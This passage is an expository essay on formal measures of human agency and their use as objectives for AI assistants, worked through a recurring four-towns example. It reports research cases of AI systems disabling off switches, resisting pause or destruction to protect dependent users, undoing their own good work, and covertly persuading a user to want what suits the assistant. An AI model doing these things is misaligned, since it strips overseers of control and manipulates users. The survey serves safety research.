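In the example of the woman and her assistant, plasticity measures how much the assistant's remark at breakfast influences where she goes. If the assistant praises town A or town B with equal probability, and she always sets out for the town it praises, her plasticity towards it is 1 bit, and so is its empowerment over her. An assistant that maximised her empowerment could ignore this influence completely, since the roads stay open whatever it says.

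Minimising her plasticity would be a mistake, though, because a person who responded to nothing couldn't follow a signpost or turn back from a flooded road. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Maximising plasticity would also be a mistake. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) computed plasticity-maximising behaviour in a few small simulated worlds. In the simplest, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In another, the agent could enter a room where it controlled where it moved or one where every step took it somewhere random, and it chose the random room.

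If a designer instead set a limit, in bits, on the assistant's influence over the woman, the limit would apply equally to good and bad influence. If she hears each morning that the road to A is open or that it is closed, with equal probability, and acts on what she hears, her plasticity is 1 bit whether the reports are true or invented.

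## Can agency be measured by the range of goals a fallible person could attain?

Empowerment does not account for human error, such as the wrong turns people take when there are no signposts. We could instead ask how likely a person would be to reach each goal she might have if she tried, allowing for her mistakes. Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure of this, called goal-attainment power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), then revised it and gave it a fuller set of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It is part of a larger objective that also covers other people and later times, but we can study it for one person at one moment.

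An AI can compute this measure without any belief about what the person wants, which suits the learning-free setting. It needs only a model of the world and a model of how she would act given each possible goal. Unlike the economists' value of flexibility, goal-attainment power still counts towns B, C and D when the assistant knows that the woman wants to go to A.

### From goals to power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states. The goal "be in B" contains every state in which the woman is in B. Her capability for goal g in state s, written C(s, g), is

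- 1 if s belongs to g;
- 0 if the course of events has ended outside g;
- otherwise, γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average assumes she acts as someone with goal g would, mistakes included. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so C is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced more the longer she takes.

Six axioms narrow down this definition. For example, C must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must rise when her prospects at the next step improve. The axioms would still allow other treatments of risk, such as penalising uncertain routes. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest formula that satisfies the axioms, which they call a pragmatic choice.

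Her power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

summed over all possible goals g. The exponent ζ has nothing to do with the loss weight of the same name in the 2023 definition. If she can choose with certainty among k goals that exclude one another, her power is log₂ k bits.

The axioms determine this second formula much more tightly:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Raising any capability raises power, an unreachable goal adds nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare. These conditions turn power into a function of a sum, to which each goal contributes some amount f(C).
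- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f curve upwards.
- Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations offers more power. Only functions of the form C^ζ, up to a constant factor, meet this condition as well, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
- If two parts of life don't affect each other, power over both is the sum of the power over each. This produces the logarithm. If the woman can also choose reliably between two dinners, for example, each combination of town and dinner is a goal, the sum inside the logarithm doubles, and she gains 1 bit.

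The requirement to ignore which goals they are closely resembles Pattanaik and Xu's anonymity axiom, so Sen's objection about flooded towns applies again.

The axiom about shifting capability is the most open to dispute. Heitzig and Potham justify it on the grounds that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If each toss decides between two goals, the second person can attain any of four goals with probability 0.5. Both people would score 1 bit with ζ = 1, and any higher ζ favours the first. But the same axiom also rewards shifting capability away from goals that are already hard to reach.

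Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. Suppose exactly one of k goals will come about. If the person can choose which, her power is log₂ k. If each goal has probability 1/k whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This argument fits poorly with another of their axioms, coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Her present state then always fulfils a goal, so the sum is at least 1 and her power can't be negative.

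### Power in the four-towns example

With ζ = 2, no discounting and only the four towns as goals, the value inside the logarithm for LEAVE is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so its score is 0 bits. DRIVE also gives 1, because A is certain and the other towns are out of reach. REPAIR gives 4 × 0.8² = 2.56, for a score of 1.36 bits.

This goal set leaves out the evenings when the woman is still at home. Coverage requires a goal for those evenings, so we can add "be at home tonight" and let her choose to stay. The next table also lists her empowerment when she has that choice.

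| Assistant's action | Power in bits, towns as goals | Power in bits, towns and home as goals | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| REPAIR | 1.36 | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| OFFER | 0.81 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| NARROW | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DRIVE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding home as a goal breaks the tie between LEAVE and DRIVE, and goal-attainment power then ranks the five actions exactly as empowerment does. Both place NARROW above LEAVE. Goal-attainment power does so because it gives extra weight to reliability. One certain goal is worth 2^ζ goals with a 50% chance each, which is four goals when ζ = 2. If ζ were above 2 and only the towns counted, the measure would rank DRIVE above LEAVE.

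### People who make mistakes

Empowerment and goal-attainment power give different values once the woman can make mistakes. Suppose someone takes down the signposts, so she picks a road at random whenever she sets out. Under LEAVE, her chance of reaching any particular town she wants falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and her power falls from 1 bit to 0.09, while her empowerment stays at 1 bit. The panel of 1,000 unlabelled switches gives almost 10 bits of empowerment, but if each switch's effect is a goal, it gives almost −10 bits of goal-attainment power.

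Most mistakes are less complete than this. Heitzig and Potham mainly use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. If the right option has value 1 and the others 0, then at β = 2 she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one.

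Now suppose an assistant decides how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal. With k options, her capability for each goal is

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

and her power is log₂(k × C^ζ). Adding an option increases k but lowers C, because it gives her one more way to go wrong. Treating k as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so the best number of options is

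k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.07 | −1.05 | 6.64 |

Unlike empowerment, goal-attainment power therefore gives the assistant a reason to stop adding options. Human error alone doesn't produce this limit, because with ζ = 1 her power would keep rising towards 2.89 bits however many options the assistant added. So the best menu size depends on ζ, which nobody measured, as well as on her error rate.

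The model of error is also crude. It treats every wrong option as equally tempting, so a list of a hundred towns is as confusing in alphabetical order as in no order. Heitzig and Potham describe a richer model that mixes Boltzmann choice with habits and lets β vary with the situation. In the 2025 version, the modelled person also expects the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The paper explains that this assumption is there to give the AI a reason to make commitments, "not for realism". A model chosen for its effect on the AI may not accurately measure how much agency a person has.

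### Does the measure invite condescension?

An assistant that expects the woman to choose badly would offer her fewer options. With ζ = 2, it would give her only one option if it expected her to pick correctly between two less than 71% of the time. This is stricter than serving her wishes would require. Suppose she is equally likely to want either option and picks correctly 70% of the time. She gets what she wants 70% of the time with a choice and 50% of the time without one, but goal-attainment power is higher without the choice.

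In the measure's defence, an assistant can often raise a person's power more by improving her judgement than by removing options. Suppose she faces 20 options with β = 2. Cutting the menu to 6 raises her power from 0.65 to 1.09 bits, while better labels or teaching that raised β to 3 would bring it to 2.40 bits and keep all 20 options. An assistant would still cut the menu if it could do nothing else, or if teaching took too long.

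The model can also treat mistakes and deliberate choices alike. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, an AI decides whether to let someone have a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. While awake, she has as much power as someone who could attain any of 100 goals with certainty. Under the long-term objective, with the AI's discount factor at 0.99, the AI would provide the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step were below about one in a million. The model uses a single probability for her taking the pill, whether by mistake or by choice.

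### How the measure relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is never lower than empowerment in a world with a single decision, if the person makes no mistakes, ζ = 1 and every possible outcome is a separate goal. For larger ζ, it is never lower than

max [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) × H(S′ | A)],

where the I in the brackets is mutual information. This expression is empowerment with a charge for noise: the more uncertain the outcome remains once we know the action, the lower the score. The result no longer holds in general once the person makes mistakes, as the unlabelled switches show.

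Empowerment also fails as a measure of agency when some outcomes aren't goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four goals and three steps in which to act. An AI can make the goals respond to her, or it can block them all and let her flip seven unrelated switches. With the switches she has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals she has only 3.70 bits, although she can reach any of them with certainty. An AI maximising empowerment would therefore block her goals and give her the switches.

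To see how often the measures disagree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, with each outcome counted as a goal. They compared empowerment with a quantity that rises with goal-attainment power, setting ζ to 1. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The measures tend to agree, but an AI that used one instead of the other would often prefer a different situation, even with no irrelevant switches and no human error.

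### Who chooses the goals?

All these results depend on the list of goals. In the next table, the list changes while the roads, the woman's abilities and ζ = 2 stay the same. As in the earlier example, she can walk to eight places from A.

| Possible goals | LEAVE | REPAIR | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four towns | 0 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Four towns, home tonight | 1 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Four towns, home at any time today | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |
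| Eight places in A, towns B, C and D | 1.46 | 2.82 | 3 |

The third row differs from the second because she wakes up at home. A goal that she already fulfils has a capability of 1, so "home at any time today" counts in full even if the assistant is about to drive her away. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this by dropping the coverage axiom and excluding goals attained at the start. Power can then be negative, and it falls to minus infinity if she can't reach any goal.

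Overlapping goals cause a related problem. Suppose A is on the coast and the list includes "be in A", "be by the sea" and "be away from home". DRIVE fulfils all three whatever she does, so she gets log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits even though she has no influence. The 2025 version suggested using goals that divide up the possible courses of events, so that exactly one goal comes true. The 2026 coverage axiom requires only that each state fulfil at least one goal.

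Trivial goals can also outweigh important ones. If each colour matters as a goal, a lamp that she can reliably set to any of 16 colours adds 4 bits. Being certain to reach whichever of the four towns she chose, or to stay at home, would give her only 2.32 bits. Her mistakes limit how much one lamp can add, but an assistant could add more bits by installing several.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. As a remedy, they consider making every possible state a goal. This removes the separate list, but whoever describes the states then decides whether A counts once or eight times, just as with empowerment. They also hope developers could derive typical human goals from what large language models have learned. This would poorly serve a person with an unusual goal, because closing the road to a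 town that isn't on the list wouldn't reduce their measured agency.

Another option is to weight the goals by importance, but then someone has to judge importance. Heitzig and Potham also propose weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. This would produce something between an assistant that empowers her and one that serves her actual wishes. In the four-towns example, let q be the probability that she wants A, and let the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is then q for DRIVE and 0.64 for REPAIR, so the assistant drives her once q exceeds 0.64. An assistant that only served her intent would drive her only once q exceeded 0.8. When the assistant is certain of her wish, these weights remove all protection for the other towns.

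### Tests so far

The mathematical results follow from the axioms and the models of behaviour, but there is much less practical evidence. In the 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated person in a small grid with a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

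This shows that a robot can learn from the objective to help a person without knowing the person's goal. It doesn't show that goal-attainment power is better than other measures, because the experiment tested no others, and any measure that rises when more squares become reachable would also favour opening the door. The 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham adds theory but no new experiment. It announces a companion paper on estimating the measure at larger scale and calls for tests with real people.

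Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a related check that a company could run on an AI system's usage records. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance, and converts the difference into a minimum number of bits of information that events provide about those goals. If the woman wants each town equally often, the repaired roads take her where she wants to go 80% of the time, against 20% by chance, which gives 1.2 bits. If the assistant always drives her to A, both figures are 25% and the result is zero.

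The check works less well for an assistant that already knows which town she wants. If it drove her there, she would succeed every time and the check would give 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, even though her choice of road made no difference. Goal-attainment power has the same problem. Both versions assume that the AI's behaviour doesn't depend on the person's goal. If we drop that assumption and apply the formula to this assistant, she is certain to reach whichever town she wants, so she scores 2 bits with the four towns as goals, more than she gets from the repaired roads.

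## What should a person's agency be compared with to tell whether it was preserved?

Measuring a person's agency at a single moment can't show whether an AI has preserved it. Suppose the woman with roads to four towns can reach each with probability 0.5. A storm then washes away the road to B, which her assistant could have reinforced but didn't. Whether the assistant failed to preserve her agency depends on the baseline for comparison.

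| Baseline | Her chance of reaching B in the baseline | Average loss per town |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The previous day | 0.5 just after the storm, then 0 | 0.125, then 0 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody ever switched the assistant on, and she hired a builder to save the road | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A fixed minimum of 0.4 for every town | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The assistant's designers have to choose one of these. The fixed minimum is the easiest to apply, but an assistant could lower someone's chances from 0.9 to 0.4 without breaching it. This standard also requires the assistant to improve the chances of anyone who starts below the minimum, which goes beyond preservation.

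### Penalties for side effects

Researchers first studied baselines in order to stop AI systems from doing damage that their reward leaves out, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their deviation measure, relative reachability, is

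d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

summed over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is how well the AI could get from s to x by its best route, with a discount for each step it takes. Without the discount, R is the probability of ever getting there. The measure is therefore the average reachability that the AI has lost, and gains don't offset losses.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for action a in state s is proportional to

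Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most reward of kind i that the AI could go on to collect. This penalty counts gains as well as losses. The auxiliary functions need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to induce cautious behaviour in a small simulated world.

Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the AI can do. If the assistant locks the woman in and keeps the key, it can let her out at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability shows no loss. We can adapt the methods by replacing the AI's reachability of states with the woman's attainability of her goals. The next table shows the results with LEAVE as the baseline, averaged over the four towns.

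| Assistant's action | Counting only losses | Counting all changes |
|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0 | 0 |
| REPAIR | 0 | 0.3 |
| OFFER | 0 | 0.125 |
| NARROW | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| DRIVE | 0.375 | 0.5 |

If all changes count, the assistant is penalized almost as much for repairing four roads as for letting three of them decay. Suppose it has only the three original actions, and its score is the chance that she gets today's wish minus β times the average change. LEAVE then scores 0.5, DRIVE 1 − 0.5β and REPAIR 0.8 − 0.3β. DRIVE scores highest when β is below 1 and LEAVE when β is above 1, so no weight makes REPAIR the single best action. If only losses count, REPAIR scores highest once β exceeds 0.53.

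Turner and colleagues had a reason to penalise gains. An AI that expects its operators to shut it down gains ability by avoiding shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues where the baseline was the AI doing nothing, the AI disabled its off switch under the versions of both methods that counted only losses, but not under those that counted all changes. But this reason concerns the AI's own power. When we measure the woman's abilities instead, we can add "switch the assistant off" to her goals, so that disabling the switch counts as a loss.

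The comparison also has to be made separately for each goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same when an AI makes one state unreachable and another reachable. If the assistant closed the road to A and built an equally good one to a town she had never heard of, comparing her total empowerment before and after would show no loss.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an AI that compared reachability with the starting state took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, a behavior they call interference.

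Comparing a person's agency with what it was at the start would be a poor way to protect it, because people use their agency partly to make choices that close off others. If a woman decides to sell her car and settle in one town for good, other towns become harder for her to reach, and an assistant using this starting-state baseline has a reason to stop her.

Comparing with a world in which the AI did nothing removes this reason, because she would have moved anyway. But it can give the AI an incentive to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another grid world, the AI earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks if the AI does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it lasts. With this baseline, every version of the penalty that counted all changes led the AI to collect the reward and then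 put the vase back on the belt.

An assistant rewarded for repairing roads could behave in the same way. If all changes in her chances are penalized, it is penalized for the improvement every day until it digs the roads up again. If only losses are penalized, it gains nothing by digging them up, but it can do so without penalty until her chances are back to 0.5.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current situation, which includes the effects of the AI's earlier actions. The AI is therefore penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and has no reason to reverse it later. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided interference and offsetting when used with this baseline.

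The comparison has to include later effects, because an AI that puts a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one in which the AI acts and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle from the start. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that if the simulation covers only a limited window, the AI may still offset its effects within that window and ignore those that come later.

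Some offsetting is also desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of an AI that opens a door on its way to the store. It should close the door if leaving it open would cause damage later, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do so, along with the incentives for harmful offsetting. The paper suggests comparing with inaction from the start and relying on the task reward to show which effects the AI should leave in place. By that standard, an assistant that borrowed the woman's car to fetch gravel should return the car and leave the gravel on the road.

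### Slow loss

A baseline that moves with events can permit a large loss in small steps. Almost any action changes someone's prospects slightly, so designers will probably want to ignore very small falls. Suppose they tolerate a fall of 1% per step. After 100 such falls, the woman's chance of reaching each town has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of what it was, without the assistant ever breaking the rule. If the baseline were fixed at the start, the same tolerance would keep her chance at 0.495 or higher.

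Removing the tolerance helps, but a moving baseline still penalizes lasting losses too lightly. If nothing else is changing, the penalties over those 100 steps add up to the total fall, 0.32 per town. A fixed baseline penalizes a loss at every step while it lasts, for a total of about 18.6. If the assistant gained 0.01 from each step and β were 1, wearing down her options for all 100 steps would be worthwhile under the moving baseline but not under the fixed one.

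One remedy is to add up the losses of agency the assistant causes, measuring each against doing nothing at that step, and to limit the total. A hundred small losses would then add up, but losses caused by storms or the woman's own decision to move wouldn't count. Yang and colleagues also compare whole episodes, measuring a bystander's empowerment over each one against what it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

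In a 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham briefly consider two stricter rules: that long-term human power must never decrease, or that it must never fall below its starting level. They warn that such rules may be impossible to satisfy. If a storm will destroy a road whatever the assistant does, the assistant may have no permissible action. The first rule would also make every improvement a new minimum.

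### The world without the AI

In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a condition that concerns people's abilities instead of the AI's. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off).

V_P is how well the person would do at P if she followed the plan she would adopt for it, with the AI switched on or off. If we treat LEAVE as the world without the assistant, REPAIR and OFFER pass, while DRIVE and NARROW fail because they lower her chances of reaching B, C and D. Gains can't make up for losses under this condition, so an action that made her certain to reach A, B and C but lowered her chance of reaching D from 0.5 to 0.49 would fail, unless the designers allowed a small tolerance.

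Like the earlier measures, non-obstruction depends on the list of goals, and DRIVE passes if the list contains only A. The list also has to exclude some goals, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal that no AI ever be switched on.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, a form of corrigibility that requires an AI to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They prove that an AI meeting this condition will show appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserve human autonomy and avoid harming the user.

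A world where nobody switched the AI on can differ from one where it is present but idle, because people without an AI make other arrangements. Without an assistant, the woman might have joined her neighbours in maintaining the roads, which would have given her a 0.7 chance of reaching each town. With an idle assistant, her chance is 0.5. An assistant that raises it to 0.6 improves on the idle world but leaves her worse off than if she had never had it.

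The comparison can also be too lenient. Suppose without this assistant she would have bought a rival one that drove her to A every day. DRIVE then passes, because B, C and D would have been out of reach anyway. Designers could prevent this by defining "off" as what she could achieve by her own means over some limited period, but they would then be comparing the AI with a world that might never have existed.

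### Harm compared with a default

Philosophers have a similar dispute about harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. The harm from an action is the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U is the person's utility, and the expectation covers what might have happened under a default action, given what did happen.

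Richens and colleagues illustrate expected harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, but treatment 1 kills nobody. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

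REPAIR involves the same numbers, since the assistant raises the woman's chance of arriving from 0.5 to 0.8. It might do this by clearing 60% of the blockages that would have stopped her, which never makes her trip worse. Or it might replace each road with a new one that is open on 80% of days, regardless of whether the old one would have been open. On 10% of days she would then be stuck at home even though the old road would have been open. The two repairs therefore differ in counterfactual harm but not in relative reachability.

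However, the formula detects a loss of agency only if U reflects one. If U is 1 whenever the woman gets today's wish, the formula counts no harm in driving her to A. If we instead calculate the harm separately for each of the four towns she might have wanted and average the results, DRIVE scores 0.375, the same as when we counted only losses.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about harm. The default might be no treatment when the question is about a drug's side effects, and standard care when it is about a doctor's negligence. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a doctor can follow the guidelines and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives no harm. In a similar case, Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default, under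 which the treatment counts as harmful.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have. The level can depend on what she is entitled to expect. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a country where tipping isn't expected. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition gives counter-intuitive results in some cases and is intractable except in simple models.

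Both groups deal with a case that side-effect penalties miss. Suppose the assistant blocks the road to B an hour before the storm would have washed it away. By the next day, she is no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Richens and colleagues can isolate the assistant's direct effect on the road from its effect on what the storm does. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the storm had no open road left to destroy. Under either method, the assistant caused the loss. An AI developer therefore couldn't excuse taking away people's options by saying that a competitor was about to do the same.

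### When people already depend on the AI

The stepwise baseline treats doing nothing as harmless by definition. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that works for every task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also argues that inaction is not always a safe policy.

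A person's dependence on an AI creates the same problem. Suppose the woman's assistant has guided her for years and she has forgotten the way. She reaches each town with probability 0.8 with its help and 0.2 without it. If she had never had an assistant, the probability would still be 0.5. The assistant now considers reducing its help, which would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Baseline | Her chance in the baseline | Effect of cutting back |
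|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing from now on | 0.2 | Gain of 0.1 |
| Nobody ever switched it on | 0.5 | Loss of 0.2 |
| Yesterday | 0.8 | Loss of 0.5 |

By making her dependent, the assistant has lowered the standard it must meet under the first baseline. Beckers and colleagues' default level would avoid this problem. In one of their examples, a golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season harms the caddy by stopping, although he would not harm someone who had no reason to expect clubs from him. Years of guidance might similarly entitle the woman to 0.8.

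But then, the more a person has come to rely on the assistant, the more harm it does by stopping, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simple model of this for an AI that maximises long-term human power. For most settings of the model, the AI lets a person pause it, unless pausing is too likely or would reduce the person's power too much. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because that loss would be permanent.

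They suggest that designers could reduce dependence by making the AI assume a small chance that it will begin to act at random, or even to minimise people's power. Suppose the assistant assumes a 0.1 chance that it will break down today. If it only guides her, her chance of reaching a town is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If it spends some of its time teaching her the way, her chance might be 0.78 with its help and 0.6 without it, or about 0.76 overall. An assistant that expected never to fail would only guide her, because 0.8 is more than 0.78.

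## Can a person lose agency while every option stays open?

Most of the measures so far depend on what a person could reach, not on how she came to want it. Suppose the assistant repairs all four roads and, through months of remarks at breakfast, brings the woman to want only town A, though she can still go anywhere. The table compares this action, PERSUADE, with plain REPAIR.

| Measure | REPAIR | PERSUADE |
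|---|---|---|
| Number of towns she can reach | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of attainabilities | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Empowerment in bits | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Goal-attainment power in bits, towns as goals | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Average loss compared with LEAVE | 0 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment in bits, if she used to choose each town equally often | 1.6 | 0 |

The first five scores stay the same because they depend only on where the roads lead and how she would act if she had each goal, not on which goal she actually has.

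Effective empowerment does fall, since she now always takes the same road. But it would fall just as far if she always went to A because she had married someone there. Weighting each town by its value to her has the same problem. If every town was worth 1 to her and now only A is, the sum drops from 3.2 to 0.8 whether the assistant or her marriage changed her preferences. The assistant could also raise the sum by making her like every town. A measure would have to account for how her preferences arose to tell these cases apart.

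### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people's desires can adjust to what is available. He took the title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from this fox doesn't count as a loss, although he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster had in mind an unconscious process, which he contrasted with deliberately changing one's own desires. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the unconscious process as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

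In PERSUADE, B, C and D stay within reach throughout, so it is not a case of sour grapes. But suppose the assistant had closed the roads to those three towns for ten years, until she stopped caring about the towns, and then reopened and repaired the roads. Every score based on options would recover the day the roads reopened, but her indifference might last. Elster thought restoring the options could serve as a test of where a wish came from. The wish should reverse if it was only an adaptation and persist if it came from experience of the alternatives. The test can't be applied to PERSUADE, because the assistant never took an option away.

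Martha Nussbaum worried more about people who don't believe they are owed anything better. She opens her chapter on the subject in *Women and Human Development* with a woman's account of living in neglect. The woman explains that neglect doesn't seem unjust to people with low self-regard, and so doesn't hurt them. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who turned down higher education, calls this self-abnegation and distinguishes it from the after-the-fact rationalising that Elster described.

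Nussbaum's remedy is to check people's lives against her list of central capabilities instead of asking whether they are content. Wanting only A conflicts with nothing on that list, unless the assistant's methods damaged the woman's practical reason, which is one of the listed capabilities. To decide whether they did, we would need to know which kinds of influence damage practical reason. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never says clearly what an adaptive preference is.

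Some adapted wishes are sensible and should not be counted as losses, such as a runner's wish to swim after a knee injury. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal of a preference to identify which ones are. Under this test, no outsider judges the woman's tastes. But an assistant that can change what she wants can probably also change her appraisal of it.

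### Legitimate changes of wish

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann asks how an AI could avoid changing people's values illegitimately without also blocking legitimate changes. An AI that froze everyone's values would block legitimate changes too. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, regardless of whether the resulting values are good.

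Ammann contrasts two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks, and could stop at any time. The other joins a cult that instils the same love with psychological techniques and drugs. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in the process. Ammann suggests that what matters is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Ammann regards a third case as ambiguous, in which a person picks up the taste from a recommender system's suggestions.

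A measure of attainable goals could include the ability to stop or reverse a change. Suppose we add "lose interest in A" to the woman's four possible destinations. If she was certain to be able to do this before any persuasion, her goal-attainment power after the repairs was log₂(4 × 0.8² + 1) = 1.83 bits. If months of persuasion have lowered that chance to 0.2, her power is 1.38 bits, and the measure now registers a loss. It would register no loss if a friend had merely recommended A and she could easily change her mind.

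This addition has two weaknesses. People sometimes choose a change because they can't undo it, as when someone makes a vow, and the measure would count that as a loss too. Ammann accepts that her criterion rules out some changes that people would have been glad of. The second weakness is that the measure depends on whether the woman would succeed if she tried to lose interest in A, but she may have no reason to try if she doesn't know that the assistant cultivated that interest.

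### Manipulation

Hidden influence of this kind is central to most definitions of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing accounts draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward. It may still not act on that incentive, because training may never have led it to the behaviour that earns the extra reward. Intent is meant to separate systematic influence from accident. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits. These conditions are hard to check for a real language model, since nobody can directly observe what it foresees. They are easy to check in the learning-free setting,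 where the assistant could have said nothing at breakfast, can predict exactly what a remark will do, and gains if the woman switches from B to A, because its car goes only to A.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the attempt to change her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence she knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But people may be unaware of a system's purpose, methods, training or even presence, and it is unclear which of these matter. Asking people whether they are aware is also unreliable, because the question can prompt a "yes". According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), covertness is a good stand-in for manipulation in general, but relying on it sometimes backfires.

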